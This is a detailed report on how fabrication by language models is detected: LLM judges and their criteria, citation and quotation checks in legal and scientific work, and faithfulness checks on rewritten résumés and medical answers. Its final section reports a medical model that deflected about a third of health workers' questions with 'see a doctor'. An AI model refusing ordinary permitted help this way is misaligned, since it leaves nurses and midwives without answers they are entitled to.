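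The effect can be large. Suppose a report would score 3 on all eight criteria, except that the model invented a biopsy result on which the diagnosis, conclusion and treatment all depend. The report now gets 0 on one criterion and at most 1 on three others, so its average falls from 3 to less than 1.9. Without the rule, a grader might have taken off a few points for accuracy and praised the rest.

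The rule's effect then depends on which facts trigger it. An invented occupation for the patient would probably not be clinically significant. The examples that do count include dates, numerical values, diagnoses and any treatment recommendation that is absent from the source documents and not marked as a hypothesis. Read literally, this would penalize a model for recommending a treatment that the original doctors had not considered, even though finding such treatments is one reason to get a second opinion. A physician judging the output would presumably not apply the rule so literally, but a language model might.

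### The same sentence under different criteria

Suppose the user's prompt includes the clinic note, so every judge can see it. The note records lisinopril 10 mg and a blood pressure of 142/88, and contains no test results. The table gives the likely verdict on four sentences a model might write in its summary, if each criterion is read literally. "Fail" means the sentence counts as fabrication or, for the HalluScore labels, as a hallucination.

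| Sentence in the summary | Chatbot criterion (Liu, Xue) | Admission-note criterion (Oss Boll) | Second-opinion criterion (Bokov) | HalluScore labels (Alansari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 4.1. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Blood pressure was 124/88. | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Potassium may have been low. | Pass | Unclear | Pass, if marked as a hypothesis | Pass |
| Doctors agree that lisinopril is the best drug for high blood pressure. | Fail | Fail | Probably pass | Fail |

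Only the plain invention gets the same verdict under every criterion. The swapped digits pass the chatbot criterion because they contradict a value that the note establishes, but they fail the second-opinion criterion because 124/88 is a numerical value that does not appear in the source. The sentence about lisinopril fails the chatbot criterion because it is an overclaim, but it would probably pass the second-opinion criterion because it invents nothing about the patient. A hospital that switched criteria could see its fabrication rate change even if its summaries stayed the same.

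### Six judges on 1,616 answers

Five of the six judges that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested are decision models, a recent kind of model that writes no free text but picks one of a fixed set of verdicts and returns a probability for each. The five are jev, d1, clef, pplx and gpt-6-luna, each from a different company. The sixth judge, gpt-6-sol, is an ordinary generative model from OpenAI, included for comparison. The main attraction of decision models is price. Judging all the fabrication items cost $3.50 with gpt-6-sol and between 2 and 25 cents with each of the others.

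The test for fabrication has 1,616 answers from two sources, and 339 of them contain fabrication. FAVABench supplied 351 answers by ChatGPT and Llama, in which people had marked errors phrase by phrase. HADTest, part of the HAD project, supplied the other 1,265. Its fabrications are artificial. GPT-4o inserted a single factual error into an answer, and two annotators validated the result.

Plain accuracy would be misleading on this test because most of the answers are clean. A judge that passed every answer would be right 79% of the time without catching any fabrications. The researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fabricated answers that the judge flags and the share of clean answers that it passes. The judge that passes every answer gets 0% on the fabricated answers and 100% on the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

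The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on fabrication and, for comparison, on factual contradiction, which the researchers tested separately with its own criterion. The last two columns give the share of fabricated answers the judge missed and the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Fabrication, both sources | Contradiction, both sources | FAVABench fabrication: missed / false alarms | HADTest fabrication: missed / false alarms |
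|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 82.7 | 77.8 | 15 / 48 | 9 / 19 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.0 | 81.6 | 41 / 22 | 8 / 7 |
| jev | 80.7 | 75.0 | 25 / 34 | 5 / 20 |
| pplx | 79.9 | 78.9 | 56 / 16 | 8 / 3 |
| clef | 71.2 | 72.1 | 74 / 10 | 28 / 2 |
| d1 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 80 / 10 | 23 / 1 |

The best judges reach 82% to 83% on fabrication, slightly above the best result on contradiction (81.6%). These figures combine sources on which the results differ widely. On HADTest, pplx reaches 94.8% on fabrication, while no judge exceeds 70.6% on FAVABench.

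Combining the sources also distorts the ranking. Most fabricated answers come from FAVABench, while nearly nine in ten clean ones come from HADTest. This helps gpt-6-luna, which catches much of the fabrication in FAVABench but also has its highest false-alarm rate there. If each source counted equally, gpt-6-luna would average 77.4% and come fourth, behind gpt-6-sol at 80.5%, pplx at 79.3% and jev at 79.0%.

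Whether fabrication is easier to detect than contradiction also depends on the benchmark. On HADTest, all six judges score 12 to 18 points higher on fabrication than on contradiction. On FAVABench, the gap is inconsistent, ranging from 5 points higher on contradiction to 4 points higher on fabrication.

The two sources define fabrication differently, which probably explains part of this. In HADTest, the fabricated answers contain either an invented entity or a fictional attribution. For FAVABench, the researchers also included answers with subjective or unverifiable statements, to match their broad criterion. They counted 48 fabricated FAVABench answers with invented content and 138 with subjective or unverifiable content, so most would not be fabrication in the narrow sense.

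Judges caught clear inventions more often than subjective or unverifiable content. Of the 48 answers with invented content, gpt-6-luna flagged all, jev 85%, gpt-6-sol 71% and pplx 67%. Of the 138 subjective or unverifiable answers, they flagged 80%, 70%, 54% and 35%, in the same order. A narrower criterion might therefore work better, at least for catching fabrication. gpt-6-luna also flagged nearly half of the clean answers, so its perfect score on invented content is less impressive than it seems.

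The mixture of types can't be the whole explanation, because even on clear inventions, gpt-6-sol missed 29% in FAVABench and only 8% of the fabricated answers in HADTest. The comparison is rough, with just 48 answers, but planted errors like those in HADTest may be easier to spot. HADTest's chromoflare device, for example, stands out next to the airplane and the automobile, whereas a model that invents something on its own tends to produce something plausible in context. The FAVABench results therefore deserve more weight for anyone who plans to use a judge on real output.

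### False alarms and the wording of the criterion

Balanced accuracy weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally, but the number of misses and the number of false alarms can be very different when most outputs are clean. On HADTest, gpt-6-luna caught 91% of the 141 fabricated answers, or about 128, but it also flagged 19% of the 1,124 clean ones, or about 214. More than six in ten of its warnings were therefore false alarms. For pplx, which caught nearly the same number of fabrications, the figure would be about two in ten.

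False alarms make up a larger share of warnings as fabrication becomes rarer. Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's outputs contains fabrication, and gpt-6-sol performs as well as it did on HADTest. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would catch 92 of the 100 fabricated ones and raise about 690 false alarms. Someone would have to check nearly 800 warnings, and fewer than one in eight would be correct.

Judges also make different mistakes under the same criterion. On FAVABench, d1 missed 80% of the fabricated answers and rarely raised a false alarm, while gpt-6-luna missed 15% but raised a great many false alarms. Part of this difference comes from the models' thresholds, which a user could adjust because the models return probabilities. A company that uses a judge to screen answers before a person reviews them might prefer gpt-6-luna, but if the company blocked flagged answers automatically, the false alarms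 would soon annoy its customers.

Liu, Xue and colleagues used only one prompt for each type of error, so it is unclear how much their results depend on the wording. Bokov and colleagues found some evidence that wording matters. Six physicians and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the same material. The researchers then used an automated search to improve a short piece of extra guidance for each criterion, without changing the definitions. On factual correctness, the average gap between the judge and the physicians fell from 1.22 points to 0.63 on cases that the search had not used.

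That is a big improvement on a 0-to-3 scale, though the typical disagreement is still more than half a point. The gap for clinical safety, however, grew slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07. The researchers had only 30 cases for this check, and they concede that some of the guidance drifted from its original meaning during the search. A prompt can produce scores closer to physicians' scores without describing the criterion better.

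### How far to trust a judge's confidence

If a judge's confidence predicted how likely its verdict was to be right, people could check only the low-confidence verdicts. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability each model assigned to its verdicts with how often those verdicts were right. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the cases where it assigns its verdict a probability of 80%.

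The decision models were somewhat overconfident on fabrication, with average confidence 8 percentage points above their accuracy. Their expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, was 0.134, or about 13 percentage points.

Confidence was somewhat useful for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Given a random correct verdict and a random wrong verdict on fabrication, the correct one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was the best result among the five types of hallucination in the study, but many wrong verdicts still had high confidence.

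The two OpenAI models made more of these high-confidence errors than the other models did. Across all five types, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Someone who reviewed only its less confident verdicts would miss most of its mistakes. The comparison with the decision models isn't entirely fair, because gpt-6-sol had to estimate its own confidence, while the decision models return a probability for each verdict directly.

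Even imperfect confidence can help decide which cases one judge should pass to another. In the best arrangement for fabrication, gpt-6-luna decides about 80% of the cases and passes the ones it is least sure of to jev, which passes about half of those to pplx. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, 2.6 points above gpt-6-sol, at about 3% of the cost. But the researchers picked that arrangement from 36 settings using the same answers they scored it on. When they picked the settings on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, balanced accuracy was 84.4%. The advantage over gpt-6-luna alone was statistically significant in that test, but the advantage over gpt-6-sol no longer was.

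### Whether judges separate fabrication from error

Liu, Xue and colleagues tested for each type of hallucination separately, so a "no" label means only that annotators did not find that type. They point out that the answer may still contain another type. For example, an answer free of fabrication could still contradict itself or ignore the user's instructions. Some answers without fabrication may also contain wrong dates and names, which would test the exclusion clause.

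When the researchers assembled the fabrication test, they left out every answer whose only labeled factual error was a contradiction. The "no" answers from FAVABench have none of the six factual error labels, and HADTest's annotators marked its "no" answers as having no error. Annotators may have missed some mistakes, but the test includes no answers meant to check whether a judge can recognize a factual error that isn't a fabrication and let it pass.

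A judge could therefore ignore the exclusion clause and flag every factual error it noticed without lowering its score. Doing so could even raise its score, because 115 of the 198 FAVABench answers with fabrication also contain a contradiction. A judge that missed an invented study but noticed a wrong date in the same answer would get full credit for detecting fabrication.

The scores of 82% to 83% thus measure how well judges tell answers with fabrication from answers with no labeled factual error, and a good general error detector might score equally well. The judges did respond to the change of criterion. The tests for fabrication and contradiction share 1,277 clean answers. On the FAVABench part of these, gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 48% when checking for contradiction and 22% when checking for fabrication. With jev the difference was small and in the other direction, at 29% for contradiction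 and 34% for fabrication. Since these answers contain no labeled errors of either kind, the differences may only mean that a judge is more cautious under one prompt than the other.

The existing labels are enough to test directly how often the judges mistake an ordinary error for an invention. The researchers' data includes 109 answers from FAVABench and 120 from HADTest that contain a contradiction but no labeled fabrication. The judges could apply the fabrication criterion to those 229 answers, and the share they flagged would be the rate of this mistake.

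## Checking whether cited sources and quotations exist

A citation is easier to test than most of what a model writes because a checker can look up the source. But citations can be wrong in several ways, and no single lookup will detect them all. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* describes an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert on AI and misinformation used GPT-4o to help draft evidence for the court. Two of the academic articles it cited did not exist, and a third was real but attributed to the wrong authors.

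### The steps and their verdicts

The checker first extracts the reference, any quoted text, and the claim the reference is meant to support. Each later step produces its own verdict.

| Step | Question | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | Does any record in the index fit it? | Non-existent source, once wider searches also fail |
| Compare the details | Do the title, authors, year and identifier agree with the record? | Real source with wrong details |
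| Find the quotation | Do the quoted words appear in the source? | Invented quotation |
| Read for support | Does the source support the claim? | Misattribution |

A checker has to confirm that a decision exists before searching it for a quotation. The search is still necessary after that, because a real case with the right date can be cited with an invented quotation. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed that people who sign court filings vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. Looking up the cases would check only the citations.

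The index also has to be independent of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had also written those opinions, which contained more fake citations.

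### A matching rule, run on one reference

Whether a record fits a reference is partly a matter of degree, because people and models both shorten titles and misspell names. A simple rule can start with the words that two titles have in common:

title similarity = number of distinct words in both titles ÷ number of distinct words in either title

The checker then applies three tests in turn:

1. If the similarity is at least 0.8, and the first author, year or identifier also agrees, the source exists. Any field that disagrees is a wrong detail.
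2. If the titles differ but the reference's link or identifier leads to a real record, a person compares the remaining fields and decides.
3. If neither test finds a record, the verdict is "not found", and the checker searches elsewhere before calling the source non-existent.

"Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT", by Walters and Wilder, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. If a model cites it with the right authors but drops "the" from the title and gives the year as 2022, the model's title has nine of the real title's ten distinct words, so the similarity is 0.9. The first author also matches but the year doesn't, so the citation counts as a real source with a wrong year.

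Suppose the model keeps the authors, the journal and the year 2023, but gives the title as "Invented sources in ChatGPT answers: a librarian's view", with no link. The two titles share only "in" and "ChatGPT" out of 16 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.125. The reference names two real people and a real journal, but the lookup finds no such paper.

Walters and Wilder counted fabricated references separately from real references with errors. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports their finding that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 generated were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

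A citation that Anthropic filed in court in 2025 is harder to classify. Music publishers had sued the company, which makes the Claude chatbot, for copyright infringement, and one of Anthropic's witnesses cited a real journal article. Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format the reference, and Claude gave the correct link, journal and year but invented the title and authors.

The citation fails the first test because its title differs from the article's. Under the second test, a person would probably record a real source with wrong details, because the link leads to a real article and the journal and year match. The existence definition gives the same result, because there is a real article whose title and authors the citation gets wrong. The evidence behind the witness's claim was real too. But someone who searched only for the cited title would find nothing, as if the article did not exist.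 A useful report on this citation would list which fields failed to match, since either label alone would mislead.

American lawyers identify a case by its name and by the volume, series and page where it was printed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* is actually printed. They count every mismatch like this as a hallucination. A checker who also searched by name might find the case at another page, and would then record a wrong detail instead of a hallucination.

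With that broader definition, they tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so more citations need checking.

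### Finding the quoted words

To check a quotation, the checker searches the source for the exact words, allowing for ordinary editing such as ellipses and bracketed letters. A quotation that fails this check may be slightly altered or entirely invented. For a set of test excerpts, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson altered real quotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". A lawyer shouldn't put the second version in quotation marks, but the court did write a sentence with that meaning. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, a plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court on the power of courts to "police themselves", but the quoted passage does not appear in the decision. A checker can call a close but inexact match a misquotation and reserve "invented quotation" for words with no close match in the source.

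A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows why quotations need a separate check. A lawyer in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case, used Claude to write a brief. While reviewing a motion to exclude evidence, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer received a $1,000 fine and that the judge required the lawyer to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

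The brief could have passed a check that only looked up the decisions, because the problem was what it attributed to them. Searching the decisions for the quoted words would have caught the invented quotations. Where the words did appear, the checker would have had to read the surrounding passage to judge whether the brief represented it fairly. An unfair representation would be misattribution. The figure of seven covers both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many were invented quotations.

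A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) takes its title from the judge's order. The revised draft needed the same check that the clerk had run on the first.

Court papers often quote sources other than past decisions. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a restraining order by a federal judge in Mississippi whose law clerk had used an AI tool. The order cited a non-existent appeals decision. It also contained invented excerpts from a state law and declarations attributed to people who did not exist. A checker would have needed an index of decisions, the text of the law and the case file to catch all of this.

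### What courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on content AI invented or distorted, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 2,184 on it on 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

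Charlotin records one or more kinds of error for each case. The 50 entries for 9 to 23 January 2026 break down as follows.

| Category in the database | Entries that include it | Items listed in those entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 47 | 92 |
| Misrepresented | 17 | 38 |
| False quotes | 10 | 22 |
| Outdated advice | 2 | 2 |

Fabrication is by far the most common category, and most of it is invented case law. In 26 of the 50 entries, fabrication is the only problem. The other 24 include a false quotation or a misrepresentation, and three of those include no fabricated source, so a checker who only looked up the sources would have found nothing wrong in those three. *Mata* is also mixed, with 10 items listed under fabricated case law, 7 under misrepresented and 1 under false quotes.

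Two weeks of decisions is a small sample, but a larger count by LawDistrict had similar results. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict counted, 53% were citations to non-existent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

These shares describe the errors that courts noticed, which probably differ from the errors that lawyers filed. An invented case comes to light as soon as the other side tries to read it, but someone has to read a real case closely to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Misattribution therefore likely makes up a larger share of unnoticed errors than of noticed ones. The mix may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false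 quotes" or false statements of law. The totals also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-drafted filings went unchallenged.

### Non-existent citations in science

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate for scientific papers by checking 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

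The researchers tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. A program extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from two large academic catalogs, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were news articles and other non-academic sources, or titles that the program had extracted badly. After the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic sources, 2.33% remained unmatched, and extracting the titles again reduced this to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

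If the researchers had skipped Google Scholar and counted every unmatched reference as fabricated, they would have reported about 1.7 million fabricated references. Even the references that Google Scholar couldn't settle were not all fabricated, since some references had failed to match before chatbots were widely used. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, so the researchers treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

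| Collection | Papers | References (millions) | Estimated hallucinated share of references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27% |

At the SSRN rate, about one reference in 52 does not exist. The researchers estimate 146,932 nonexistent references for 2025 across the four collections, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

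The method assumes that ordinary error has stayed at its old level. If authors had begun to cite more material that no catalog covers, the excess would include those references too. But across arXiv's subfields, the excess correlates with the estimated use of language models in writing (r = 0.441), and individual papers follow the same pattern. Invention is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the rise, though the method cannot identify which references were invented.

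Spot checks often miss invented references because an affected paper usually contains only a few. The growth came mostly from papers in which fewer than one reference in ten was unmatched, and Fortune (2026) reports another count in which the vast majority of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. If a paper has 50 references and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

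Existing safeguards miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

### When the index is incomplete

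The main weakness of a lookup is that real sources can be missing from the index. How much a failed lookup proves depends on how often that happens and on how common inventions are. Suppose that a share f of references is fabricated, that the index lacks a share m of the real ones, and that fabricated references never match anything. The fabricated share of the references that a checker fails to find is then

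f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × m)

Suppose the index lacks 2% of real papers. If 0.39% of references are fabricated, as in the arXiv papers, only about one in six of the references that the checker can't find is fabricated. If 18% are fabricated, as in the references that GPT-4 generated for Walters and Wilder, more than nine in ten of those it can't find are fabricated. A failed search is therefore much stronger evidence of fabrication for a reference straight from a chatbot than for one in a finished paper.

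The usual remedy is to search in more than one place. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* adds Google Scholar to its two catalogs, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, checks each reference against three sources. The audit also tested a program that could help decide which missing references to investigate first. Using only a reference's text, the program could often tell whether it was fabricated, in part because fabricated references listed fewer authors. When given one fabricated and one real reference from a model whose references it had not been trained on, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time.

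Another remedy is to let the checker leave a citation undecided. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a program in which a language model searches legal databases and the web, then marks each citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. Their test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. With GPT-5, it wrongly flagged 25%, confirmed 40 of the others through further searches and left 33 undecided. Someone still has to check the undecided citations, but marking them as pending avoids wrongly accusing a lawyer of inventing a case.

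Such a program can also raise false alarms for reasons other than missing records, and GPT-5 raised many. It caught 84.4% of the errors that the researchers had planted in excerpts from real briefs, up from 58.2% when it could not search. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that the researchers ran with the Opus 4.8 model, caught fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. A few of the apparent false alarms, more than ten in all, were genuine citation mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots existed.

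GPT-5 and most of the other models found over 80% of the non-existent cases. Some were probably easy to spot because the researchers made them by changing volume and page numbers to implausible values. The cases that chatbots invent tend to look more ordinary. Wrong page references were the hardest errors to catch, and GPT-5 found 52.8% of them. Page numbers for many opinions are available only in paid databases, and about a fifth of the opinions the programs retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

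How much a failed lookup proves also varies by country. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal has described checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, people who represent themselves are among the most likely to draft with a chatbot, but they often can't afford the commercial databases.

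An index can also list works that do not exist. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the court declined to punish an honest mistake. Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for untraceable works, which appear there only because papers cite them. The same problem affects the scientific estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which accepts a title if several papers cite it, so an invented reference will pass once enough authors copy it.

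### What the existence check lets through

The largest gap is misattribution, where a real source is cited for a claim it does not make. Zhao and colleagues describe this as more common than citing non-existent sources and harder to detect. Detecting it requires reading the source and understanding both it and the claim. Programs can do some of this. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of planted misrepresentations, but weaker models caught only around half.

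Lee sorts legal hallucinations into eight types and thinks current technical measures alone are unlikely to deal with three of them: real cases with distorted facts or reasoning, misleading paraphrases of textbooks or articles, and real sources that rely on invented ones. A citation of the third type passes a check because the cited source exists. A citation to one of the planted papers about bixonimania would have passed similarly.

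A legal research tool that searches a database of real cases before answering can still cite a case for a rule that the case doesn't contain. In a Stanford study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues (2025) therefore judged whether each answer was correct separately from whether it was grounded, meaning whether the cited authorities supported it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. A correct answer can still cite a real case that doesn't support it, and a check that only confirms the case exists would miss this error.

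Confirming that a source exists also doesn't show whether it is still valid. Two of the 50 entries from January involve case law that a later court had overturned. A court will have a record of such a decision, and the quotation from it may be exact.

Finally, the check covers only claims that come with a citation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that ended in penalties and fees of more than $110,000, a filing cited invented cases. The correction deleted the cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. According to Vaquill AI, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. An existence check would have passed the new version because those statements no longer had citations to look up.

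## Checking output against a supplied document or a record of actions

A claim without a citation can still be checked against a definite record. If a user asks a model to rewrite a résumé, the record is the original résumé. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps with tools such as a file reader or a search engine, the record is the log of those steps. In both cases the checker has the whole record, so a careful search will find everything in the output that is absent from it. But fair inferences and background knowledge are absent from the record too, and the checker can't tell them from inventions by this search alone.

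### From claims to counts

Suppose a woman's résumé lists a job as a sales assistant at a garden center from 2021 to 2024, two new colleagues she trained there, and basic Spanish. A model rewrites it to present her as a sales assistant with three years of retail experience who trained a team of five, speaks Spanish and holds a first-aid certificate.

The checker splits the new version into claims, searches the original for each one, and labels it.

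| Claim in the new résumé | What the original contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as a sales assistant | The same | Supported |
| Three years of retail experience | A garden center job, 2021 to 2024 | Inferable |
| Trained a team of five | Trained two colleagues | Altered |
| Speaks Spanish | Speaks basic Spanish | Altered |
| Holds a first-aid certificate | Nothing | Absent |

The result depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. If "trained a team of five and holds a first-aid certificate" counts as one claim, a wrong number and an invented certificate get the same label. The checker also has to judge whether a detail can be inferred from the source or is absent from it. "Used to dealing with customers" follows from the job, but "regularly beat her sales targets" doesn't, even though many readers would accept it.

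The same labels can give different error rates, depending on what is counted. The rate is 60% if it counts the three of five claims that depart from the original, 20% if it counts only the one claim that is absent from the original, and 100% if it counts résumés with at least one problem.

The applicant may have a first-aid certificate that she left off her résumé, but adding it is still a fabrication relative to that record. The model had no way to know about the certificate, and a rewritten résumé should contain only what the original supports. The true remark about ACE inhibitors in the earlier clinic example is different because it drew on background knowledge.

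### Invented qualifications in rewritten résumés

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how often a model adds content to a résumé when tailoring it to a job ad. For each of ten fictional résumés, Takano listed every claim it contained and plausible qualifications the candidate lacked, such as certificates and software skills. Takano paired each résumé with two job ads, a close match and a stretch, each asking for something the candidate didn't have.

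Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each ad under each of three conditions, producing 180 outputs, 60 per condition. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a judge from another company, compared every output with the original résumé and the two lists, and sorted each problem it found into one of five categories.

With an ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 outputs contained at least one unsupported claim, and outputs averaged 6.80 findings each. Of the 408 findings, 237 were new claims with no basis in the original, 81 were altered claims, and 57 credited the candidate with something on the list of things they lacked. The other 33 were dropped qualifiers (such as "basic") and invented identity details. The invented identities appeared in 6 outputs, where the model made up names because Takano had left them off the résumés to protect privacy.

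Only some of these findings are fabrication in the narrow sense. Takano gives exact counts by category for a second set of 60 outputs, which the model wrote with the same prompt and a person then corrected.

| Category | Before review | After review | Fabrication in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Item the candidate lacks | 47 | 14 | Yes |
| New unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | Often |
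| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | Usually not |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | No |

The first two categories account for 53 of the 413 findings before review, or 13%. If all 244 new unsupported claims were also inventions, the share would be 72%. The true share depends on how many of those claims are specific inventions, such as a project that never took place, rather than vague boasts.

That category is also among the hardest to judge. Takano checked 20 outputs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on whether there was any fabrication in 17 of them. All three disagreements were about embellishments in the new or altered categories.

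Altered claims usually describe real experience wrongly. The model called one designer who had also done some web development a "Design Engineer", a title that was not in the résumé. This is closer to an error than to an invention, because the job was real and had a different title. The model made more of these changes when a candidate's two specialties were far apart. Changes to roles and their scope rose from 12 for a designer who also did web development to 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in localization (adapting products for other countries). Each count covers 12 outputs, but there was only one résumé at each distance, so the pattern is tentative.

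The figure of 58 in 60 is therefore a rate of unfaithful rewriting. An output can count among the 58 just for omitting the word "basic" once.

Takano tested two remedies. One was a prompt guardrail, strict rules that forbade the model to add unsupported facts, upgrade qualifiers, present experience in one field as experience in another, or hide gaps. This reduced the findings by 86%, to 0.92 per output, and eliminated invented identities and dropped qualifiers. But half of the outputs still contained at least one finding. Of the roughly 55 findings that remained, 40 were new unsupported claims, which the rules explicitly prohibited.

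In the other remedy, a human reviewer corrected outputs from the ordinary prompt. Findings fell by 59%, from 6.88 to 2.82 per output, and the share of outputs with at least one finding fell from 96.7% to 75%. The reviewer fixed every invented identity but only about 55% of the new claims and missing qualifiers. The review also introduced a finding into one output that had none.

The guardrail looks better on these totals, though the difference in the share of affected outputs was not statistically significant. The reviewer did slightly better on requirements the candidates didn't meet. With the ordinary prompt, the model claimed 47% of the time that the candidate met such a requirement. The guardrail cut this to 5.3% and the reviewer to 1.8%. Takano recommends using both remedies together but has not tested the combination.

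The human reviewer's result may not carry over to a recruiting firm. The reviewer, Takano, worked from a sheet that listed every true claim, but a recruiter would probably have only the original résumé and less time. However, Takano suggests that software could help reviewers by highlighting what had changed.

The study also shows that invented content can raise a quality score. On a scale from 1 to 5 for fit with the job ad, résumés written with the ordinary prompt scored 4.88 and those written with the guardrail scored 4.55. The ordinary prompt's lead came partly from qualifications the model had made up to match the ad. An employer could then ask the applicant about them in an interview.

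A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did little better with the ordinary prompt. It invented no identities, but 18 of its 20 outputs had at least one finding, and the average was 4.65 findings per output.

### Sorting the flags on medical answers

A judge that looks for departures from a document tends to flag too much, and a second judge can sort the flags. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used this method to choose a model for an offline phone app that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Three models answered the same 2,989 questions under three prompts. For each question, every model received the same set of up to three passages from clinical guidelines.

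The first judge, Lynx, is a model built to detect hallucination, and it passes or fails each answer. Ren puts its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, at between 0.36 and 0.57 depending on the model and prompt. Many of its false alarms were answers that left something out or declined to help. The second judge, GPT-5, reads every answer that Lynx failed and sorts it into one of four main groups:

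- a contradiction of the passages, such as a wrong dose
- an unsupported addition, meaning a clinical claim that the passages do not support
- an omission
- a refusal

Only the first two count toward Ren's final rate. An incomplete answer may be unhelpful, but it invents nothing.

Sorting the flagged answers can reverse a conclusion. In a separate test, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the model Ren chose for the app, originally told users to see a doctor in response to about a third of the questions. Ren then wrote a new prompt that asked for concrete first steps. The table shows how GPT-5 sorted the flagged answers under each prompt. It omits a few that GPT-5 found unclear.

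| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported addition | 28 | 55 |
| Omission | 63 | 26 |
| Refusal | 27 | 7 |
| All four groups, share of answers | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Contradictions and additions only, share of answers | 2.6% | 3.3% |

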